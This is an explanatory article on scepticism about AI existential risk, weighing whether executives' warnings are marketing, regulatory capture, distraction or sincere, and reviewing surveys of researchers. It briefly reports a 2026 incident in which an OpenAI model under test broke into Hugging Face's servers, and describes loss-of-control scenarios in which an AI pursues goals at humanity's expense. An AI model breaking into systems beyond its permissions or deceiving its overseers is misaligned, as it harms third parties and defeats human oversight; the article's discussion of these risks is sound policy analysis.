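# Public and Political Scepticism about AI Existential Risk and the Role of Commercial Incentives

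## What the sceptics doubt

Scepticism about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) covers several loosely related doubts about the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. The chief executives of the companies that build AI are among those who make this claim, and they stand to earn a great deal by selling the technology. Many commentators have concluded that the warnings are marketing, a bid for favourable regulation, or a way to divert attention from other issues.

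In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people widely took the post for either a terrible public-relations blunder or calculated fear marketing by a company about to go public. Axios pointed out that influential figures in the field had been giving similar estimates for years.

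An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Some philosophers also use the term for any event that would permanently cut short what intelligent life could become, but the public argument is mostly about extinction and loss of control. A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control, for example by testing whether a model deceives its overseers. Frontier AI companies do some of this research themselves, so a safety researcher who warns about AI may also be an employee of one.

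### The warnings

People who warn about AI describe two broad kinds of disaster. In one, somebody uses a powerful AI system to design a biological weapon or launch a devastating cyberattack. In the other, humans lose control of the system itself. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, described how that might happen in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). A machine more intelligent than people could wipe them out without hating them, much as people who wash their hands kill bacteria without bearing them a grudge. It might be pursuing some unrelated goal and find a use for the resources people live on. Altman called this probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, though he guessed it was still some way off. He also worried about software that improves itself, because progress might look slow for years and then become too fast to manage.

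The main public warnings run as follows.

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in which, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounted, he argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, nuclear weapons included.
- 2 December 2014: The physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.
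- 11 January 2015: More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, including all three founders of DeepMind, put their names to a letter asking for work on "robust and beneficial" AI, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.
- March 2023: Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and thousands of others asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
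- 30 May 2023: Hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call, according to Kathy Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

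These documents differ a good deal in strength. The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, does not mention extinction. Its signers wanted research on reaping the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", a goal almost anyone in the field could endorse. They included Yann LeCun, who later became one of the best-known sceptics.

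The May 2023 statement was much blunter. Its signers asked that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" become "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". That is nearly the whole text, and it includes no probability, no account of how extinction would come about and no policy. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had the idea of a single sentence, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it. Meta's leaders did not sign, but the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI.

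Readers inclined to trust the statement could point to the professors on the list, while suspicious readers could point to the three chief executives. Within days, newspaper commentators were suggesting that the real motive was public relations or a wish to shape the coming regulation.

### Four attitudes called scepticism

Someone described as a sceptic about AI risk may hold any of four attitudes, and they call for different evidence.

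The plainest form of scepticism is disbelief in the risk. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026), the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx writes of "futuristic scenarios that will never come into being in the first place". Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) treats the danger as a story that the AI industry imposed on everyone else, with the help of a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. Disbelievers should be open to persuasion by evidence about what the machines can do and whether people can control them.

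Distrusting the people who warn about AI is different from doubting the danger, since someone could distrust them and still fear AI more than they do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and is even willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, and Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

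Other people believe in the risk but give it low priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied to the extinction statement on the website fast.ai the day after the statement appeared. The writers conceded that the year's progress had perhaps raised the chance of some future AI system wiping out humanity. But they were "not convinced" that reducing that chance was a global priority, because other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that whatever harm one fears from a rogue machine, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to cause it, and to do so earlier. This is a good reason to work on misuse first, but it doesn't show that the later danger is any smaller.

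Finally, people may accept that the risk is real but oppose a particular policy for dealing with it. Amodei, for example, signed the extinction statement in 2023, yet he wrote in 2026 that the pause others had proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then". In his view, the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra months would have been of little use.

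Commentators often fail to distinguish these attitudes. A legislator who votes against an AI bill may disbelieve in the risk, consider it a low priority, or dislike that particular bill. A poll that asks whether AI might end humanity measures belief but not salience, which is how much the issue matters to people relative to others, such as rent or health care. Many sceptics hold several of the attitudes at once. Marx, for example, both distrusts the companies and disbelieves the claims of existential risk, but these two positions need separate arguments. A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, which may turn out to be true or false.

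### Rival explanations of the warnings

Anyone who distrusts the companies owes some account of what they gain by frightening people. Critics have offered three.

The hype explanation is that companies warn of catastrophe because it makes their products look powerful to customers and investors. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that AI is enormously expensive and its business model still speculative, so the investment pays off only if people use the technology in every part of their working and private lives. They will do that only if they think it is extraordinarily good, and a machine that could end civilisation sounds more than able to handle work emails. Serazio does not accuse anyone of lying. He thinks the warnings help to sell the product "intentional or not", and that the danger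 could be real as well. This makes his version easy to believe and hard to refute, since proof that companies believe their own warnings would not count against it. Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that when insiders talk of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

The distraction explanation is that talk of extinction serves companies by drawing attention away from harms AI does now. Marx combines it with a version of the hype explanation, adding in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that doom stories impress investors. His example of a present harm is a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. He writes that OpenAI had banned the future killer's ChatGPT account over violent conversations, but that its leadership decided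 not to tell the authorities and a second account stayed open. Natasha Lennard, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), points to data centres and AI weapons. An essay in Scientific American had already made the same complaint in response to the 2023 statement, listing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by automated management software.

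The distraction explanation assumes that attention to extinction reduces attention to AI's other problems, but it might instead increase attention to all of them. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued the latter when he released the extinction statement, and he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate problems that governments also had to address.

The capture explanation is that companies warn of AI risk to obtain rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. This would be a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. The rule might be a licence or a costly safety test that a giant company can afford and a small competitor cannot. In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), Atal Ahmadzai argues more broadly that corporations orchestrate a panic to invite regulation that protects existing power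 and leaves the public exposed. He also thinks companies can benefit by deflecting legal responsibility. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ahmadzai argues that if the public thinks of the model as an agent that "went rogue", it will ask fewer questions about the flawed procedures and hurried competition behind the failure.

Critics tend to list capture and distraction together, but the two aims call for different things from regulators. A company trying to distract regulators would want them to leave its present products alone, whereas one seeking capture would lobby for rules that impose some costs. Lobbying records can therefore help to distinguish the two, though a large company may want strict rules on one subject and none on another.

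The sincerity explanation is that those who warn mostly believe what they say, even if they also gain from saying it. Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), calls the other three explanations "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives voiced the same fears before they had companies to promote, and that frightening the public would be a very stupid way to sell software. Krueger, the professor behind the one-sentence statement, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, that the "corporate PR stunt" explanation was demonstrably false because the concerns go back decades. He allowed that the executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mainly desperate, a few years from building something that scares them and hoping somebody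 would step in and defuse the race.

Altman's 2015 post fits this account well, since he wrote it before OpenAI existed, but it does less to undermine Serazio's. An executive may have believed something for a decade and still benefit commercially from mentioning it in the year of a share sale. The warnings could also be sincere and still be wrong. Ball suspects that the industry has told its story so successfully that it has come to believe it.

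### The opposite suspicion

People who distrust a manufacturer usually suspect it of hiding a danger, and many suspect AI companies of understating the risk so that they can keep building. Coxon made this kind of complaint on resigning. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, and the unease over that change reflects the same suspicion. Someone who thinks this way may assume that an executive's public warning is milder than what the company says in private.

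Alexander defends the executives' honesty but mentions two facts that lend this suspicion some support. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, and the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. A former employee who did sign would have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The other fact is that LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio and says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

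## How much a warning from an interested party is worth

Under Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, how much a warning should change someone's belief in a danger depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not. The motives of the person giving the warning matter only to the extent that they change those two probabilities.

Suppose someone thinks a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it were dangerous and 0.1 if it were not. Out of 1,000 technologies like this one, 100 are dangerous, and the expert warns about 80 of them. The expert also warns about 90 of the 900 harmless ones. So 80 of the 170 warnings are correct, and hearing one should raise the person's estimate from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent.

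Now let the warning come from a company that sells the technology and gains something by sounding alarmed. It would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. That makes 90 correct warnings and 540 false alarms, and belief should rise only to about 14 per cent. In general, where D is the danger and W the warning:

P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W given D) × P(D) + P(W given no D) × P(no D)]

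The probabilities are invented, but they make different kinds of warner easy to compare. Each row below starts from a belief of 10 per cent.

| Who might warn | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Seller who gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
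| Someone who warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| Seller who hides real dangers and invents false ones | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% | 16% |

Self-interest weakens a warning and, at worst, usually makes it worthless. A warning is evidence against the danger only in the bottom row, where the seller is more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear. A company might behave this way, for example by boasting that a weak product was dangerously powerful, then going quiet on its lawyers' advice once the product became dangerous. But anyone who treats a chief executive's warning as a reason to feel safer is assuming that AI companies behave this way, and needs evidence for it.

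A weak warning can also add to a strong one. Someone whose estimate is 47 per cent after hearing the expert should raise it to about 57 per cent after hearing the seller too, but only if the expert and the seller formed their judgments independently. Ten executives who have read the same book and want the same investors provide much less evidence than ten who reached their views independently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race to build machines smarter than people, make a related point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real, and they ask readers to study the technology instead of the executives. This is good advice for people who can assess a technical argument about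 machine goals, but most people cannot, and for them the credibility of those making the argument is a large part of the evidence.

### Capture theory, bootleggers and Baptists

The capture explanation draws on an economic theory that is much older than the AI industry. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. Stigler reasoned that an industry gains more from rules that keep newcomers out than from cash subsidies, because any newcomer could claim a share of the cash. By 1971, the board that licensed American airlines had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

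Stigler's most useful example for judging AI laws is about truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. The number of stations would have been irrelevant if the purpose had been to protect the roads. In an AI bill, a similar sign of regulatory capture would be a threshold or exemption that makes no sense as a safety measure but fits the interests of a particular company.

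Stigler's theory has weaknesses that people who use it tend to leave out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his statistics also have a more innocent explanation. States with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and Stigler thought this was because railways there had less to fear from them. But those states may have been less populated, so that heavy trucks endangered fewer people. Later events also fit the theory poorly. Within a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry fought. The biggest firms don't always get the best terms, either. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent.

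A rule that burdens small firms can still be a good rule. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2022) recounts the example of drug testing from Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory. Large companies can afford the tests far more easily than small innovators can. So even if a safety law were proven to favour OpenAI or Google, the public might still need it.

Bruce Yandle explained how an industry gets such rules past the voters. As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised that businesses sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares the situation to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because the bars can't compete with them that day. Politicians can then reward the bootleggers while the public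 hears only about morals. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) notes that scholars had by then applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the comparison to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published a week after the extinction statement. He cast the believers in existential risk as Baptists ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers, in his account, were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. He argued that the bootleggers generally win, citing the banking reform that followed the 2008 crash, after which the banks that had been too big to fail grew larger.

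Andreessen also said that researchers and campaigners who earn a salary by studying AI's dangers are probably bootleggers. This stretches the idea a long way, because a bootlegger in Yandle's story profits from the law itself, while a university researcher profits, at most, from people's interest in the subject. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay, followed Andreessen's link for universities that pay people "to attack AI". It led to a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

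Yandle's bootleggers do not need to preach, because the Baptists do it for them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about AI themselves, so they either play both roles or fit the story poorly. Andreessen conceded that the Baptists may be sincere, and that the bootleggers can use them as cover "even when the Baptists are right". The comparison is about who gains from a law, so he had to argue separately that the danger is imaginary, on the grounds that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and so cannot want to kill anyone.

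Andreessen is an interested party too. His firm, a16z, invests in the start-ups that he expects regulation to hurt. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the charge in an interview with one of the firm's partners, on a podcast the firm sponsored. A later a16z essay uses the same comparison and presents the firm's political programme as a defence of small builders against entrenched companies. An investor in AI would be likely to call it safe whether or not it was, so by Bayes' rule Andreessen's reassurance should count for less, just as Altman's alarm should.

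### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology but presents them as a cause for dread instead of hope. For example, a critic might believe an advertiser's claim that an app can read people's desires and steer their choices, and be horrified by it, when neither of them has checked whether the app can do this. The technology site Vice applied the idea to AI doom in a podcast with Vinsel as the guest, and admitted that its own journalists were often fond of criti-hype.

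Vinsel's original targets were mostly academics and journalists, who need a large threat to have something important to write about. He returned to the subject in 2024, complaining that scholars who deplore the harms of technology tend to study the latest much-hyped invention, though hardly anyone uses it yet and it cannot be causing the harm. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises that argument. The argument resembles the distraction explanation, except that the critics themselves lose sight of present harms, and no company has to plan the distraction.

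Andreessen makes a similar complaint about the people who build the technology. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The precedent is awkward for a sceptic because the bomb worked, however vain Oppenheimer may have been. Criti-hype is a fair complaint when the critic has not checked what the machine can do, but not when somebody has checked the promoter's claim and found it to be true.

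### Speaking against one's own interest

People find speakers more credible when they argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams ran the classic experiment in 1966. Students read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, who wanted the courts to have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

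Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained more of the mechanism in 1978. They had students read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment at the expense of business, and varied what the students were told about his background and audience. Students who had reason to expect the opposite view found the speech more convincing. Two kinds of suspicion were at work. Listeners may suspect reporting bias, where the speaker knows the truth but finds it convenient to say something else, or knowledge bias, where the speaker is honest but has seen only one side.

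Most of the argument over AI executives is about reporting bias, or whether they mean what they say. Knowledge bias may matter as much. People who already think AI will be enormously powerful are the most likely to found an AI company, and they then spend their days with others who agree. They could pass Andreessen's polygraph test and still give the same warning if the danger were small, so sincerity does not by itself lower the rate of false alarms in the calculation.

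Speakers can still persuade listeners who know their motives. Lucas Coffman and Paul Niehaus (2014) had sellers talk to buyers over an audio link about an iPad, a lottery and a delayed payment. The buyers knew that the sellers earned more if the price went up, but the sellers still persuaded them to offer more. PsyPost reported on research in Brazil after the 2018 presidential election, in which some participants learned that an economist who praised the new president's policies was hoping for a government job. Such ulterior motives did less damage when the message reinforced what the listener already thought.

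An accusation of bias can also make a speaker less persuasive, even if their arguments are no worse. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had told people beforehand that it was biased against their side. If the public dismisses AI companies' warnings, that may be because critics have called them marketing, so the dismissal is poor evidence that they are marketing.

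Economists have a stricter test than whether a speaker seems reluctant. A signal is informative when a liar would lose more by sending it than an honest person would. Anyone can sign a one-sentence statement with almost no sacrifice, but few people would give up a well-paid job over a danger they had invented. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement was a signal of the same sort. Companies can also send such signals by delaying a product or backing a law that binds them.

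Andreessen's advice to "watch their actions, not their words" amounts to this test, and he thinks the executives fail it because they keep building. This is a serious point, but they could keep building without acting in bad faith. An executive who believes that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway may prefer to be the one who does it, and may believe, sincerely or through self-deception, that this makes the world safer.

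### Is "our product may kill you" a statement against interest?

A sandwich shop that warned customers about its own food would be speaking against its interest. Manufacturers of dangerous products have mostly played down the risks, as Swoboda and colleagues say executives did in the tobacco and energy industries. If AI were like tobacco, a warning from its makers would deserve the credit that Walster's students gave to a criminal who argued against his own interest.

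But the comparison with cigarettes fails in one respect. Cigarettes already on sale harm smokers, whereas an AI executive who talks of extinction usually means a future system. Customers can therefore buy today's model without fear, and according to the hype explanation, the warning may even help sell it by impressing them.

Whether a warning helps the company also depends on who hears it, so no executive can be sure of the net effect in advance. Investors may take it as a sign that the technology will be powerful. Engineers who worry about AI may prefer an employer who admits the problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention the suspicion that chief executives are pandering to such people and to lawmakers. Regulators may respond with a rule that keeps rivals out, or with one that shuts down the company's best product. A court might treat the warning as proof that the company knew of the danger.

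What executives leave out can also be informative. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Altman did not mention his old claim about the greatest threat to humanity when he addressed Congress in 2023. He listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects instead. Leaving out the most frightening item makes sense if he feared what legislators might do about it, but hardly if he was trying to frighten them into granting a monopoly.

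The wording of a warning matters for the same reason. A company that says "AI could be catastrophic, so a careful company like ours must lead" is close to advertising itself. Its warning would be more credible if it admitted a problem with its own product, as in "The model we sell now helped our testers plan an attack, and we are withdrawing it." Most public warnings by AI executives are closer to advertising, because they name no product and promise no sacrifice. They deserve more weight than sales talk but much less than Hinton's resignation.

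### Does talk of extinction distract?

Critics usually put the distraction argument in a sentence or two of an interview. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it as a formal argument so that they could test each part. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate, in which they argue for regulating themselves.
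- Companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians write proposals about future systems.

The argument's next premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes now. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect was happening, whether talk of extinction was causing it, and whether it would distract anyone.

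Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that fear caused the increase, and the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply. Executives were prominent in the debate, as they are in the politics of most rich industries, but many who signed the extinction statement had no company to protect.

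They found little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be an odd policy if the company wanted people to focus on those risks. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes caused by the largest models.

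Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They accept that there may be some trade-off, since work such as removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. But like Hendrycks, they doubt that attention to one risk must come at the expense of the others.

Risto Uuk and his co-authors are persuasive on causes but less so on distraction itself. Attention to present harms may have grown, as they report, but more slowly than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. The warnings failed to produce a law because Newsom vetoed the bill, but legislators and campaigners had spent months on it, so the warnings may still have drawn attention away from present harms. Experiments can help answer this by comparing people who have read about extinction with people who have not. It is also relevant to a discussion of interested parties that Uuk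 works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 letter on AI research and has campaigned on existential risk since.

The formal argument is about effects, while the distraction explanation is about what companies gain and perhaps intend. A company could try to distract the public and fail, or it could succeed by accident if its chief executive honestly answered a question about extinction and newspapers reported only that answer.

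### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of the warnings overlap, and a company may have several motives at once, but the explanations still lead to different expectations. Some of these expectations are only tendencies. For example, a sincere executive under pressure from competitors might lobby against a costly rule, and a hyped company's shares might fall for unrelated reasons.

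| Explanation | Who warns | What companies lobby for | How investors react | What the public attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Mainly people with AI to sell, and most loudly around launches and fundraising | Nothing in particular, so long as it does not slow sales | They value the company more highly after a warning | How powerful the products are |
| Capture | Leading companies, while start-ups and open-source developers object | Licences and costly tests that rivals will struggle to meet, with exemptions for themselves | They favour the leaders over small rivals when such rules look likelier | The danger of AI in the wrong hands |
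| Distraction | Companies with the most to lose from rules on current products | Voluntary promises or rules on future systems, and no rules on present ones | They are relieved when pressure over current products eases | Extinction more, present harms less |
| Sincerity | People with and without a stake, some of whom warned before they had one or lost money by it | Rules that would bind themselves as well as their rivals | They show no steady enthusiasm, and some alarm if the company slows down | Possibly both kinds of harm, since the warnings are not meant to hide anything |

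## Do experts with nothing to sell worry less?

If money explains the warnings about AI, experts who earn nothing from AI companies should worry less than those who earn money from them. One way to check is to survey many researchers and compare those in universities with those in companies. Another is to check whether the people giving the warnings were already worried earlier in their careers, before they had anything to sell.

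### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest round, which people who had published at leading AI venues answered in 2024. Alexander opens his case against the corporate-plot theory with this survey. Over half of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have more priority. Alexander notes that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

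AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how Grace's team tried to keep its 2023 survey, which had nearly the same design, from drawing mainly people who already feared AI. The team wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people about $50 to take part. Fifteen per cent responded, which is respectable for a mailing of that size. Of those who began, 95 per cent finished, so unworried people were not giving up when they reached a question about extinction. The team also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than humans. Few of these people can have taken part to spread alarm, yet their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole group.

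The median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5 per cent in 2016, when OpenAI was a new non-profit laboratory with no product to advertise.

The exact numbers aren't very reliable, though. In the 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in full, respondents were randomly assigned different wordings. The median estimate was 5 per cent among people asked about the chance of extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, but 10 per cent among people asked about the same outcome from one particular cause, human inability to control AI. The first risk includes the second, so it can't be less likely, and these figures are better read as rough expressions of worry than as calculations. Other researchers have found that college graduates give estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by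 lightning. Of the AI researchers who answered a further question in 2023, 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected harsher criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, said that almost any result on some of the questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism. The survey's funding and contributors are also open to suspicion. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 round, and Grace and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and Hendrycks for their help. Grace replies that money for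 such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias.

These are good reasons not to quote 5 or 10 per cent as a forecast, but they don't explain as well why so many academics gave such figures. Someone who believes the danger is one in a million might say 1 per cent when asked for a percentage, but would be very unlikely to say 10.

### Why only 3 per cent name extinction

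In April 2026, the journal Nature reported that only 3 per cent of AI scientists name existential risk as their top worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, offering no payment. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the number invited.

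One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use came top with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk got 3.4 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to speculative dangers.

This result can be consistent with the AI Impacts result, because the two teams asked different questions. Someone who puts extinction at 10 per cent and AI-assisted fraud at nearly 100 per cent may well name fraud as the bigger worry. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey seem to have thought this way. Of those who rated a list of possible harms, 86 per cent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and most of the researchers in the survey also gave extinction or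 something like it at least a 5 per cent chance.

An open question also draws answers on many topics, so a low share for one topic does not mean that everyone else considers the problem imaginary. Only 4 per cent named privacy, for example, and 1.3 per cent the environment. The coders also counted "alignment and control", at 4 per cent, separately from existential risk, although the fear that humans will lose control of AI is much the same worry. If no answer fell into both categories, the two total 7.4 per cent, slightly more than the share who named jobs.

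The 3 per cent figure therefore measures salience. It is still evidence against the idea that dread is widespread in the profession. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks or balanced them. Someone can hold that view and also fear extinction. Among the AI Impacts respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

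Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking scientists for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts points to the London team's low response rate and to the fifth of completed surveys that the team left out of its analysis. Both complaints have some merit, and neither team is neutral about how much attention extinction risk should get.

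### Industry and academia compared

Three surveys put the same questions to AI experts in universities and in companies, so they can be used to check whether experts' concern depends on where they work. AI Impacts compared extinction estimates by group in the 2023 round of its survey. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the London answers, reports on the sectors in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The third survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), is much smaller. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship with which he was affiliated.

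| Survey | Number who answered | Response rate | Measure | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | 2,778 | 15% | Median chance of extinction or similar | At least 5% | At least 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4% | Share naming existential risk as top worry | About 3% | About 3% |
| Field | 111 | 10% | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.57 |

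Company researchers are no more worried than academics in any of these surveys, and if anything they are slightly less worried. Field's industry group was a little more inclined to call the risks overstated, but his averages imply that it had only about 14 members, so the difference could easily be chance. The London survey gives firmer evidence. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7 per cent of them named hype as their top worry, compared with 4 per cent of university researchers.

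The comparison has a serious gap, however, because these surveys don't show how employees of frontier AI companies compare with professors, and those employees are the people the critics have in mind. "Industry" in the surveys covers anyone who works on AI for a firm, including people who build fraud filters for a bank, and most of them have no connection with OpenAI or Anthropic. People at the frontier companies may well be much more worried than either group in the table. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

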